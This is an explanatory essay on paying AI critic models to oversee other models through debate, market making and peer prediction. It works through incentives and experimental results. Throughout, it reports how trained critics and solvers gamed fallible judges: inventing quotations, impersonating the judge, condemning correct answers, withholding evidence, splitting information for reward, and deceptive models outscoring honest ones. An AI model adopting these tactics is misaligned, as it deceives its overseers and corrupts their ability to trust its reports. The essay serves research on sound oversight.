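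The guarantee also has a small margin and a large computation bound. With three levels of splitting, the honest prover's minimum is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. A slightly erratic judge could easily obscure differences this small. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents with this protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

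### Does a debate help the judge?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recount that Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 tested debates about passages that only the debaters could read. Debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for its answer, partly because the debaters could quote evidence to the judge. The gains were smaller when Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weaker judges on mathematics, code and logic without hidden passages. Critics in a market would often lack the advantage of hidden text, because a judge deciding whether two answers contradict each other can read both. Kenton's tests are therefore the closer match.

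Elasky and colleagues looked for what determines whether debate works, testing five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw an answer and, in debate, also heard from a critic who could agree or disagree with it. Debate raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 points when the debater was Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or the largest Qwen model, though the Qwen pair gained only 7 with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs gained nothing.

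In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's statements. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the arguments it was given. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but overseers can test for both conditions with little effort before they open a market.

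People may gain more from debate than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three turns each. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

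With AI judges, the same debates had mixed effects. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

Judges also respond to things other than evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary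 rhetoric may have a smaller effect, but training a critic would also select for rhetoric that sways the judge.

A stronger judge helps. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated debate as a game between a judge and two debaters, and gave every model an *Elo rating*, the measure used in chess, for each role. Judges' ratings rose with general ability, but debaters' ratings stayed flat on most question sets, perhaps because a more able liar also faced a more able opponent.

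The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed through a chain of models, where each trusted model vets a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the weaker of two chess players would score about one point in eleven games, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. The estimate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other.

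### What critics learn from a fallible judge

These experiments mostly used models without further training. Training is a harder test because it rewards whatever persuades the judge. An encouraging early result came from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which showed that debaters trained against copies of themselves made their judge more accurate. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, closing 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and did so in nearly every solution by 60% of the way through training.

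In early runs, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In one prompt, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only real flaws, but after training with that prompt, the critic rarely conceded anything. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed them.

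A critic market can easily stop some of this by having a program compare every quotation with the recorded answers, but that check can't catch a misleading account of what a real quotation means.

In *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters proposed and criticised answers to mathematics problems, and a much smaller Llama model judged them. The proposed answers became more accurate during training, but after about 50 steps the judge began to reject more and more correct ones because critics had learned to condemn every answer in harsh language. Some critics first agreed with the answer and attacked it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Each setting was run only once, though other experiments by the same team gave similar results.

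*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias towards whichever debater speaks second. Overseers can reduce this bias by having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. Models were also more persuasive when they defended what they had believed beforehand, which gives honesty a modest advantage.

More rounds of debate may help during training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests. A rebuttal by the solver made up for much of the weakness of Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the most successful of many attempts instead of training, and also found longer debates harder to exploit. Exploiting a judge doesn't require exotic attacks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026),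 models exploited AI judges of school mathematics with ordinary wrong solutions.

### When false claims pay

The critics in both training experiments faced no penalty for attacking a correct answer. Under the filing rule, any claim with a chance of success is then worth filing, which fits the critics' refusal to concede. A penalty changes this only if it is large enough given the judge's error rate.

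Let u be the share of true claims that the judge upholds and v the share of false ones. A critic who knows that its claim is false still expects to gain if v is above s/(1 + s). For honest filing to pay and dishonest filing to lose money, the penalty must satisfy:

v/(1 − v) < s < u/(1 − u)

| True claims upheld | False claims upheld | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.11 to 4.00 |
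| 70% | 30% | 0.43 to 2.33 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 to 1.50 |
| 55% | 50% | 1.00 to 1.22 |

If the judge upholds false claims as often as true ones, no penalty can deter false claims without equally deterring true ones. Even less frequent errors by the judge make it harder to use the low penalties that suit questions about the bridge's safety. At a penalty of 0.1, false claims earn critics a net reward on average once the judge upholds more than one in eleven of them. The overseers would then have to raise the penalty and accept that critics will withhold some well-founded suspicions.

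Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. If they erred equally often in both directions, only penalties between 0.74 and 1.36 would work. A market's judges might be right more often, because the debate topics were probably harder than most disputes about whether two passages conflict, and half the judges in the study began with a false belief. But rhetoric would narrow the range. If a critic's style raised v from 40% to 48.6%, the shift that Liu and colleagues measured, the minimum penalty would rise from 0.67 to 0.95.

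Using several judges can widen the range of penalties that work. If three judges each uphold 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote upholds 78% of true claims and 22% of false ones, and any penalty from 0.28 to 3.63 works. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, votes weighted by confidence raised human groups from 45.8% to 65.3% correct, and discussion after the debate added nothing. Panels of AI judges gained little from a vote, and going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give way even when they were right. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

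An average error rate can still mislead the overseers. A judge that upholds 10% of false claims overall might uphold 90% of false claims that the model ignored a safety margin. Once critics discover this, they will mostly file claims of this kind, and a penalty of 1 won't deter them. Overseers therefore need to estimate v from the claims critics are currently filing, and repeat the estimate as training continues.

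## Paying critics for changing the judge's mind

A judge can state a probability that each claim is true instead of ruling for or against it, and overseers can pay critics by how far their arguments move that probability. Katja Grace once suggested buying the truth from a liar in a similar way, by paying them whenever their information changes your mind. By the time nothing they add can change your mind again, you will hopefully believe the truth. Evan Hubinger turned the idea into an AI training method in *AI safety via market making*.

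### The training loop

The overseen model's task is to predict what the judge will think in the end. For a yes-or-no question, one run has four steps:

1. The model predicts the probability that the judge will give after reading all the arguments.
2. A critic, who can see this prediction and question the model, writes an argument meant to move the prediction as far as possible.
3. The model reads the argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing.
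4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability.

If the judge's final probability is p\*, the model's penalty for each prediction p is:

−p\* log p − (1 − p\*) log(1 − p)

The critic's reward for each argument is |p_new − p_old|, the distance that the prediction moved.

Suppose the model first predicts that the judge will put the chance of the bridge failing at 60%. The critic cites a survey that found solid rock under both piers, and the prediction falls to 30%. Next, the critic points out that a flood later washed away part of the riverbed, and the prediction rises to 45%. Nothing else changes it, and the judge's final answer is 45%. The critic earns 0.30 for the first argument and 0.15 for the second. The model's penalties for its three predictions are 0.734, 0.738 and 0.688. Since 0.688 is the lowest possible penalty when the judge ends at 45%, training pushes the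 model to predict 45% before it reads any arguments. After training, overseers keep the model and discard the critic.

For open questions, the model gives a probability to every answer the judge might write. The critic's reward is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new and old predictions, which measures how badly the old prediction forecasts the new one.

Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the price the wrong way loses money. But Hubinger's critic gets the same reward for moving a prediction away from the truth as for moving it towards the truth, so the method depends on later arguments to correct misleading changes.

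### What a stable prediction means

Hubinger explains the method by imagining a market on what the judge will end up believing. The current price is p, and a trader has an argument that would change the probability to q. The trader can buy tickets before making the argument. For each dollar spent, the average return is the larger of q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p). At a price of 45 cents, an argument that would raise the probability to 80% returns an average of $1.78 per dollar.

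Anyone with an unused argument of this kind can therefore profit, so the price can be stable only when nobody has one. A stable price should reflect every argument that traders know, including those nobody has made. Hubinger sees this as an advantage over debate, where the judge hears only the best case for each of two positions.

But an opinion can be stable without being correct. One commenter on *AI safety via market making* imagined a first argument that persuades the judge to give an extreme answer and read nothing further. No later argument could change the judge's answer, so the model's prediction would be stable. Hubinger also accepts that, even after people have heard every counterargument, some false arguments may persuade them more than any true ones.

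Another commenter asked what the model would do with questions that take the judge far longer to settle than any in its training. If the judge were an educated person in 1690, for example, the question might be whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still dispute centuries later. If every training run stopped after ten rounds, the model might learn to predict the judge's opinion at round ten, which could be almost arbitrary on such a question. Hubinger would end a run only when the predictions settle, but he could not say how the model would treat questions that take longer to settle than those in training.

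### Releasing information in small pieces

Paul Christiano concluded that Grace's scheme would fail because a liar paid for every change of mind would split each piece of information into tiny parts. Hubinger's scheme removes some of this incentive by paying for how far the judge's belief moves, so moving the judge from 60% to 30% in ten small steps earns the same 0.30 as doing it at once. Under the divergence formula, making the same move in two equal steps cuts the total reward from 0.18 to 0.09.

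A critic still earns more by splitting up its evidence when the evidence points both ways. Suppose a critic knows how 100 coins landed, and the judge estimates the number of heads as the heads seen so far plus half the coins not yet seen. If the critic earns the distance the estimate moves, it earns about 4 on average by showing all the coins together. If it shows them one at a time, the estimate moves by 0.5 per coin and the critic earns 50.

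The critic must therefore be *myopic*, which here means that it maximizes only its reward for the current step. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a myopic imitator, which would never imitate someone badly now to make its task easier later. A myopic critic trying to lower the prediction will immediately use everything that lowers it. It will leave out whatever would raise the prediction, but the critic in the next round can earn a reward by supplying it.

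Hubinger proposes asking the judge, with the model's help, how likely the model or the critic is to be planning ahead, and adding the answer to the training penalty. He expects this to be easier than the equivalent check for debate, because debaters have to plan several moves ahead within a debate but must not plan beyond it, and it is hard to tell how far a plan reaches. In market making, any plan longer than one step is a warning sign. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that optimises one step at a time, so that models do not learn multi-step plans for earning rewards in ways their developers did not intend.

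Myopia does not stop a critic from lying. To address this, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate and keeps a copy of the critic from each round for later critics to question. If a lie moves the prediction from 45% to 10%, the next critic can expose it, move the prediction back and earn 0.35, but the liar has also earned 0.35. Lying stops being rewarded only when the model has learned that critics will expose such lies and no longer changes its prediction in response to them.

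### Adding a long list of numbers

Rohin Shah objected that market making would need much longer arguments than debate. Suppose the judge has to find the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, halving the disputed part of the list about ten times would leave a piece short enough for the judge to check. In market making, the judge has to work out the total and has no reason to believe a critic's claim about half the list, so the critic must show all 1,023 additions.

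Hubinger replied that critics could cite the model's own answers. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the model's answers for its two halves are x and y, and x + y = z.

Suppose a model is asked to add up 3, 5, 2 and 7, and it answers 8 for the first half, 9 for the second and 18 for the whole list. The critic cites the 8 and the 9, and the judge can see that the total should be 17. As in earlier sections, the critic has found a contradiction. The judge does only one addition, however long the list is. To leave critics nothing to exploit, the model must be right about single numbers, which the judge can check directly. It must then also be right about pairs, then about lists of four, and so on.

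In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extends this proof from sums to computer programs. The judge checks one step of a program and relies on the model's answer for the remaining steps. If critics can also refer to long texts without copying them out, the method can settle any question that some program is guaranteed to answer. This covers more than NEXP, the class of questions that debate with cross-examination can settle. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model, and Hubinger notes that a critic facing such a model earns nothing.

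Shah's first worry was about training, when the model still makes mistakes. A critic can then cite a wrong answer that the judge can't check, and the model will learn another wrong answer from the judge's verdict. Another commenter added that the risk grows with the length of the list. If a model gets 1% of its additions wrong at random, a total that depends on 1,023 additions will almost certainly include a mistake.

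Wrong answers can also support each other. In Shah's example, the model's answers are 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. A critic can defend either answer by citing the other, and each follows correctly from the other, so comparing them reveals no contradiction. Hubinger's proof avoids such circles because every step leads to a shorter list and eventually to a single number. Questions about the bridge have no such order, so one answer might be that the joints will stay dry because the drains are adequate, and another that the drains are adequate because the joints will stay dry.

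Shah thought circular arguments might not matter much in practice, because the truth usually has many arguments in its favour and all of them would have to fail. Debate has an extra defence, since the opponent sees the whole chain of argument and can point out a circle if it is short enough.

### When the true answer earns the critic nothing

In Shah's other coin example, the model and the critic can see all the coins, but the judge sees only those that the critic reveals and counts half of the rest as heads. Suppose 70 of 100 coins are heads and the critic reveals one coin in each of ten rounds. If it picks coins at random, the judge will see about seven heads and add 45 for the 90 hidden coins, for a total of about 52. Training rewards the model for predicting the judge's final opinion, so the model's best answer is about 52, even though it can see that 70 coins are heads.

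Even if all ten coins were heads, the judge would stop at 55. The model is therefore penalized for telling the truth, however myopic the critic is. A cleverer judge could avoid this by adding up the model's answers for smaller groups of coins, as with the list of numbers, but Shah doubted that judges would find such a strategy for every question.

If the critic has time to reveal every coin, Hubinger's argument implies that the model will answer 70 from the start. Its prediction will never move, so the critic will earn nothing. Shah pointed out that the critic could keep earning by revealing a random coin in some rounds and nothing in others. The model could no longer predict what the judge would see, so its predictions would keep moving.

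Shah argued that this critic is myopic because its habit of choosing at random raises its reward in each separate round. Hubinger disagreed, because the habit raises reward only through its effect on how the model has learned to predict. A critic that is myopic in his sense treats the model as fixed and looks for the best argument against it. Shah then asked how anyone would train such a critic, and guessed that the method would not reach the truth even with unlimited data. Hubinger answered that training on one step at a time at least gives critics no reason to look further ahead, but that making sure they don't would take additional oversight, which might not work. The discussion includes no experiment testing either view.

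### Experiments with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes's project for a 2024 course on AI alignment, showed that openly available language models could play the two roles. Holmes did not train the models, and neither did Gho and colleagues, who ran a larger test in 2025.

The same model played both roles. As market maker, it stated a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. As trader, it read these and wrote one sentence meant to move the number as far as possible, with instructions not to make anything up. One question was whether it is morally wrong to clean dishes with dishwashing liquid, and the answer in the sample prompt is 0.0. The process ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three numbers were within 0.2 of each other.

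The researchers tested 16 models on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds of moral judgment (ETHICS). The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the final answers were than the first ones.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
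|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. On TruthfulQA, the largest Llama model improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by an average of 1. Qwen3-8B gained between 11 and 18 points on all five question sets, but GPT-OSS-120B became less accurate on four of them. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models gain most because they can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers. They also report accuracy up to 8 points higher than with debate, but don't break this result down by model.

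The experiment does not show that paying critics works, because the trader received instructions instead of rewards. There was also no separate judge. The market maker was revising its own opinion, so some of the gain may come from answering the question again. Testing this would require a comparison in which the model reconsiders without hearing any arguments.

The stopping rule was also loose. Predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 count as stable, although they are still rising and have already changed the answer from no to yes. Because nobody trained the trader to win, the results are not evidence about slow release or Shah's coins. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not test how well the method resists deceptive traders.

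### Paying for what survives

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh examine a more basic problem with paying for a change of mind. A true statement can mislead if the critic leaves something out. In their example, an event has a probability of 0.1. Learning one fact raises it to 0.4, and also learning a second lowers it to 0.2.

Suppose the event is that the bridge fails. The first fact is a photograph of a crack, and the second is a record showing that the crack has not grown in twenty years. A judge who sees only the photograph is right to estimate a 0.4 probability of failure. In their example, such a record exists in a third of the cases with a photograph like this. The probability of failure is 0.2 in those cases and 0.5 in the rest, which averages to 0.4.

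If the bridge fails, the photograph alone will have improved the judge's logarithmic score by log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, and both facts together by only log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. The difference is larger if the judge values the information when it arrives, before knowing whether the bridge will fail. The photograph alone then seems to be worth:

0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) = 0.31

The same calculation for both facts gives 0.04. A critic paid on the judge's first impression therefore earns seven times as much by hiding the record.

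Their remedy, the *marginal-value mechanism*, waits until all the arguments are in. Copies of the same model take turns adding information, and after each turn the judge notes what they would decide at that point. The process ends when a copy expects to earn nothing by adding more. Using everything they have learned, the judge then estimates how much each contribution improved the decision:

reward = value of the decision after the contribution − value of the decision before it − cost of the contribution

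If a second critic produces the record, the judge ends at 0.2 and uses that probability to score the first critic's move from 0.1 to 0.4. The first critic's reward is 0.2 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.6/0.9) = −0.05, and the second critic's is 0.09. This is the logarithmic market rule for forecasts, with the judge's final probability in place of the outcome. The table compares the first critic's rewards under each scheme, ignoring costs and assuming that the prediction of Hubinger's model changes exactly as the judge's opinion does.

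| Payment based on | Photograph only, never corrected | Photograph only, corrected later | Both facts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First impression | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Marginal value | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

The mechanism punishes a critic for leaving something out only if someone corrects the omission. Two critics can share 0.31 if both keep quiet about the record, but only 0.04 if they reveal it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore set no limit on the number of critics, so that another copy can always join and earn the 0.09.

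The judge must also remember everything it learns. In another of their examples, someone choosing between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes learns that legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy and that boiling removes the toxins. If they use the fact about boiling only to assess the warning about legumes and then forget it, the best they can do is eat rice. This matters for judges who settle a dispute one narrow point at a time, because what they learn about one point may change the main decision.

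### What the theorem promises

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove what happens if every copy plays the best strategy from each point onwards. They call a contribution *inextensible* if nobody can profit by adding to it, or if every profitable addition would meet a reply that removes the profit. The photograph alone fails this test, because producing the record earns 0.09. The photograph and record together pass if nothing else is relevant.

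According to the theorem, the first critic makes the inextensible contribution that looks most valuable to the judge at first sight, and all the other critics stay silent. The proof works backwards. A critic won't add something if a later critic would make it unprofitable, so the first critic can work out which contributions will stay profitable.

In theory, then, the first answer already accounts for the best objections and the judge has little to read. But the theorem assumes that all the copies have the same information and that the judge draws exactly the right conclusion from whatever they reveal. It also assumes that the judge can assess how reliable a critic's statement is, so it doesn't account for lies that might fool the judge. Carro and colleagues' human judges were far from this ideal and were still often wrong after a debate.

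### When the truth costs too much to defend

The mechanism can leave even a perfect judge with the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example with two possible decisions, the right one worth 1 and the wrong one worth 0. For the bridge, the decisions could be to keep it open or to close it, and the judge at first prefers to keep it open.

A critic could cite a sensor reading that favours closing the bridge. Another critic could then change the judge's mind back by replying, at little cost, that the sensor has been unreliable. A detailed study would show that the reading was correct and that the bridge should close, but presenting it costs 100, and nobody will spend that much to improve a decision by 1. The first critic can foresee that this reply would turn its reward negative, so it never mentions the reading and the bridge stays open.

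Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right answer. In this example, the loss is 1 and the cost is 100, so the limit would hold but be very loose. They suggest using such limits to compare oversight methods.

Larger rewards could help. If the right decision about the bridge were worth 1,000, a critic would gain 900 by presenting the study. The critic with the cheap reply would expect this and stay silent, so the sensor reading would stand without anyone paying for the study. This deterrent works only if the critics already know what the study would show. If they would have to carry it out first, a cheap doubt can still sway the judge.

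### Settling on the evidence itself

Hossain and colleagues let the collected evidence decide the outcome, not the judge's final opinion. Their market closes after a fixed number of pieces, K. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of the evidence that support each of two answers, the market settles on the first answer with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ))

The number τ controls how random the outcome is. If 60 pieces of evidence support one answer and 40 support the other, the first answer wins 88% of the time when τ = 0.1.

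A trader who has bet on one answer may want to hide evidence for the other. The market always waits for K pieces of evidence, so hiding one leaves room for another that supports the trader's side. Such a swap can change the probability by at most 1/(2Kτ), or 5 percentage points for K = 100 and τ = 0.1. Hossain and colleagues prove that when the possible effect of withholding evidence is small enough, a trader can gain almost nothing by being dishonest, whatever the other traders do.

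Overseers can cut the effect to half a point by raising τ to 1 or by collecting 1,000 pieces of evidence instead of 100. If they raise τ, the answer with 60 pieces of evidence wins only 55% of the time. Collecting more evidence keeps the 88% win rate, but someone has to verify ten times as much.

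## Paying critics by comparing their reports

If overseers cannot rely on any judge, they could pay each critic according to how its report compares with other critics' reports on the same claim. This requires no answer key or verdict, but comparing reports in the wrong way gives critics a reason to report what they expect others to say instead of what they found.

### Why agreement rewards the obvious

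The simplest rule pays critics when their reports match. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces this rule to a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. If the picture shows an Iberian lynx, a player who recognises the species is more likely to score by typing just "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Critics paid this way would likewise leave out their specialist knowledge, which is what overseers most need from them.

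Critics would have the same reason to keep quiet. Suppose two critics separately read pairs of answers like the ones about corrosion and say whether each pair conflicts. One pair in five does. Each critic says "yes" to 60% of the pairs that conflict and to 10% of the pairs that don't, and their mistakes are independent. Each therefore says "yes" to 20% of all pairs. The second critic has a 40% chance of saying "yes" if the first has found a conflict, and a 15% chance if the first hasn't.

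Suppose a critic earns 1 for matching the other critic's report. If it has found a conflict, its expected payment is 0.40 for saying "yes" and 0.60 for saying "no". If it has found nothing, the expected payment for "no" is even higher. Both critics will therefore always say "no", and their matching reports will give the overseers no information.

### Paying for added predictive power

*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays for a report according to how well it helps to predict someone else's. In one version, a critic receives:

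log P(other critic's report, given this critic's report) − log P(other critic's report)

In the example, the two critics can earn the following amounts.

| This critic | Other critic | Chance of the other's report, before | After | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 40% | +0.69 |
| Yes | No | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |
| No | Yes | 20% | 15% | −0.29 |
| No | No | 80% | 85% | +0.06 |

Agreeing on "yes" now pays eleven times as much as agreeing on "no", because a "yes" is rarer and harder to predict. A critic who has found a conflict can expect to earn 0.10 by reporting it and lose 0.08 by hiding it. A critic who has found nothing can expect to earn 0.01 by answering "no" and lose 0.14 by answering "yes". Each critic therefore does best by being honest if the other is honest too.

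When the two critics disagree, both lose 0.29, so overseers can't tell from the payment which one was right. To identify an unreliable critic, they need more critics, because it would then lose in most of its pairings.

The payment scheme also needs up-to-date probabilities. If both critics said "yes" to every pair, each would earn 0.69 every time according to the table, 25 times the 0.028 that honest critics average. Once the overseers recalculated the probabilities, "yes" would be certain in advance and the payment would drop to zero. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, online workers who played a simple peer prediction game many times soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers who received a fixed fee were more truthful. Lehmann points out that this game was unusually easy to rig and that telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the fixed fee. Comparing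 some reports with trusted answers can also work better than peer prediction.

### A small model that scores larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used this payment to score and train language models. Each round has three roles. The *source* is the model whose answer earns the score, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a third model, called the scorer below to avoid confusion. The scorer estimates how likely the target's answer is, first on its own and then with the source's answer to refer to. The source earns the difference:

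log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target)

Every participant takes a turn as source and as target. The scorer only has to estimate how likely a piece of text is, not whether an answer is true, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores. The answers were 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning.

The researchers took 37,079 questions in 85 subjects from existing tests and used the correct answers only to check the results. To test whether the score could repair a dishonest model, they first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, and its accuracy fell. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with a model of 0.135 billion parameters. They then trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs.

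This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on an AI judge's ratings recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the scorer. But the honest copies outnumbered the deceptive one three to one, which made the scorer's task easier.

The researchers also tested how well each method distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the scorer's size, and generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because a weak scorer depends on the source to work out the target's answer, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly. A capable scorer can work out the answer by itself, so the source makes little difference. The trend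 also held for a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human ratings.

Honesty is easier to measure this way than correctness. When the participants had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. A 7-billion-parameter AI judge had the highest correlation in the comparison, at 0.24.

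Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about a bridge are more like mathematics than general knowledge, but a critic market would also cover subjects where wrong answers might score higher than right ones.

A smaller scorer isn't reliably better either. When one copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers therefore recommend trying several scorers on questions with known answers and keeping the best.

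### When deceptive models are in the majority

In another test, Qiu and colleagues instructed one, two or three of four Llama copies to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones. When at least half the copies were deceptive, those copies scored higher than the honest ones, so training on these scores would have taught dishonesty.

A scorer with 0.36 billion parameters was harder to fool. It still favoured honesty when two of the four copies were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were. The researchers also compared what each copy earned with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With the small scorer, honesty earned more overall in every mix of honest and deceptive copies.

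These copies followed a prompt, and nobody trained them to coordinate for reward. Critics in training would have many rounds to discover joint strategies, as the online workers did. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover only participants who deceive on their own, and that guarantees against collusion remain an open problem.

### What the theorems assume

The first theorem requires all participants and scorers to share a *common prior*, meaning that they agree on how likely every combination of answers is before seeing their own. Honest reporting is then an *equilibrium*, which means nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change. It also pays everyone at least as much as any other equilibrium.

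That second guarantee depends on scorers predicting accurately, which the theorem assumes they are rewarded for. If critics started saying "yes" to everything, such scorers would adjust their probabilities and the payments would stop. The scorers in the experiments received no rewards and did not adapt, so the theorem does not guarantee that they could withstand a coordinated strategy.

Critics from different developers are unlikely to share a prior. The second theorem allows priors to differ if all of them come from the same population and don't differ too widely. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and of scorers are both at least:

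16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

Here, I is the largest payment or loss that any pair of reports can produce, and L is the largest gap between two priors in the log probability of a report. A is the number of possible reports, ε is the most that anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

For the two critics above, I is 0.69. If priors differ by at most a factor of two, L is also 0.69. For the gain from lying to be less than 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 11,500 critics and as many scorers. Fewer may be enough in practice. Experiments with four participants gave good results, but this theorem doesn't guarantee them with so few.

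Both theorems are about reporting beliefs honestly, and an honestly reported belief can still be false. If critics share an error, as language models often do, each critic's mistaken report helps predict the others' and earns a reward.

### A market that settles itself

Peer prediction collects separate reports, and overseers still have to combine them into one answer. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do both at once. Critics arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small probability α. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A critic who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives:

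r × log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

This has the same form as the marginal-value payment in the previous section, except that it uses the last critic's probability instead of the judge's final probability.

Suppose the market forecasts whether the corrosion answers conflict and opens at 20%. The critics are as reliable as before. The first finds a conflict and raises the forecast to 60%, and the second agrees and raises it to 90%. The third finds nothing and lowers it to 80%. After many more critics, the market closes at 95%. The first critic earns 1.01, the second earns 0.32 and the third loses 0.08. The third lost because an honest report can be wrong, but honest reports still earn the most on average.

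A critic near the end could cheat by misleading the last one. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, a forecaster believes an event has a 49% chance but reports 99%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing, trusts the report and also says about 99%. If the second forecast settles the market, the first forecaster's penalty is only 0.055 for lying, compared with 0.693 for telling the truth.

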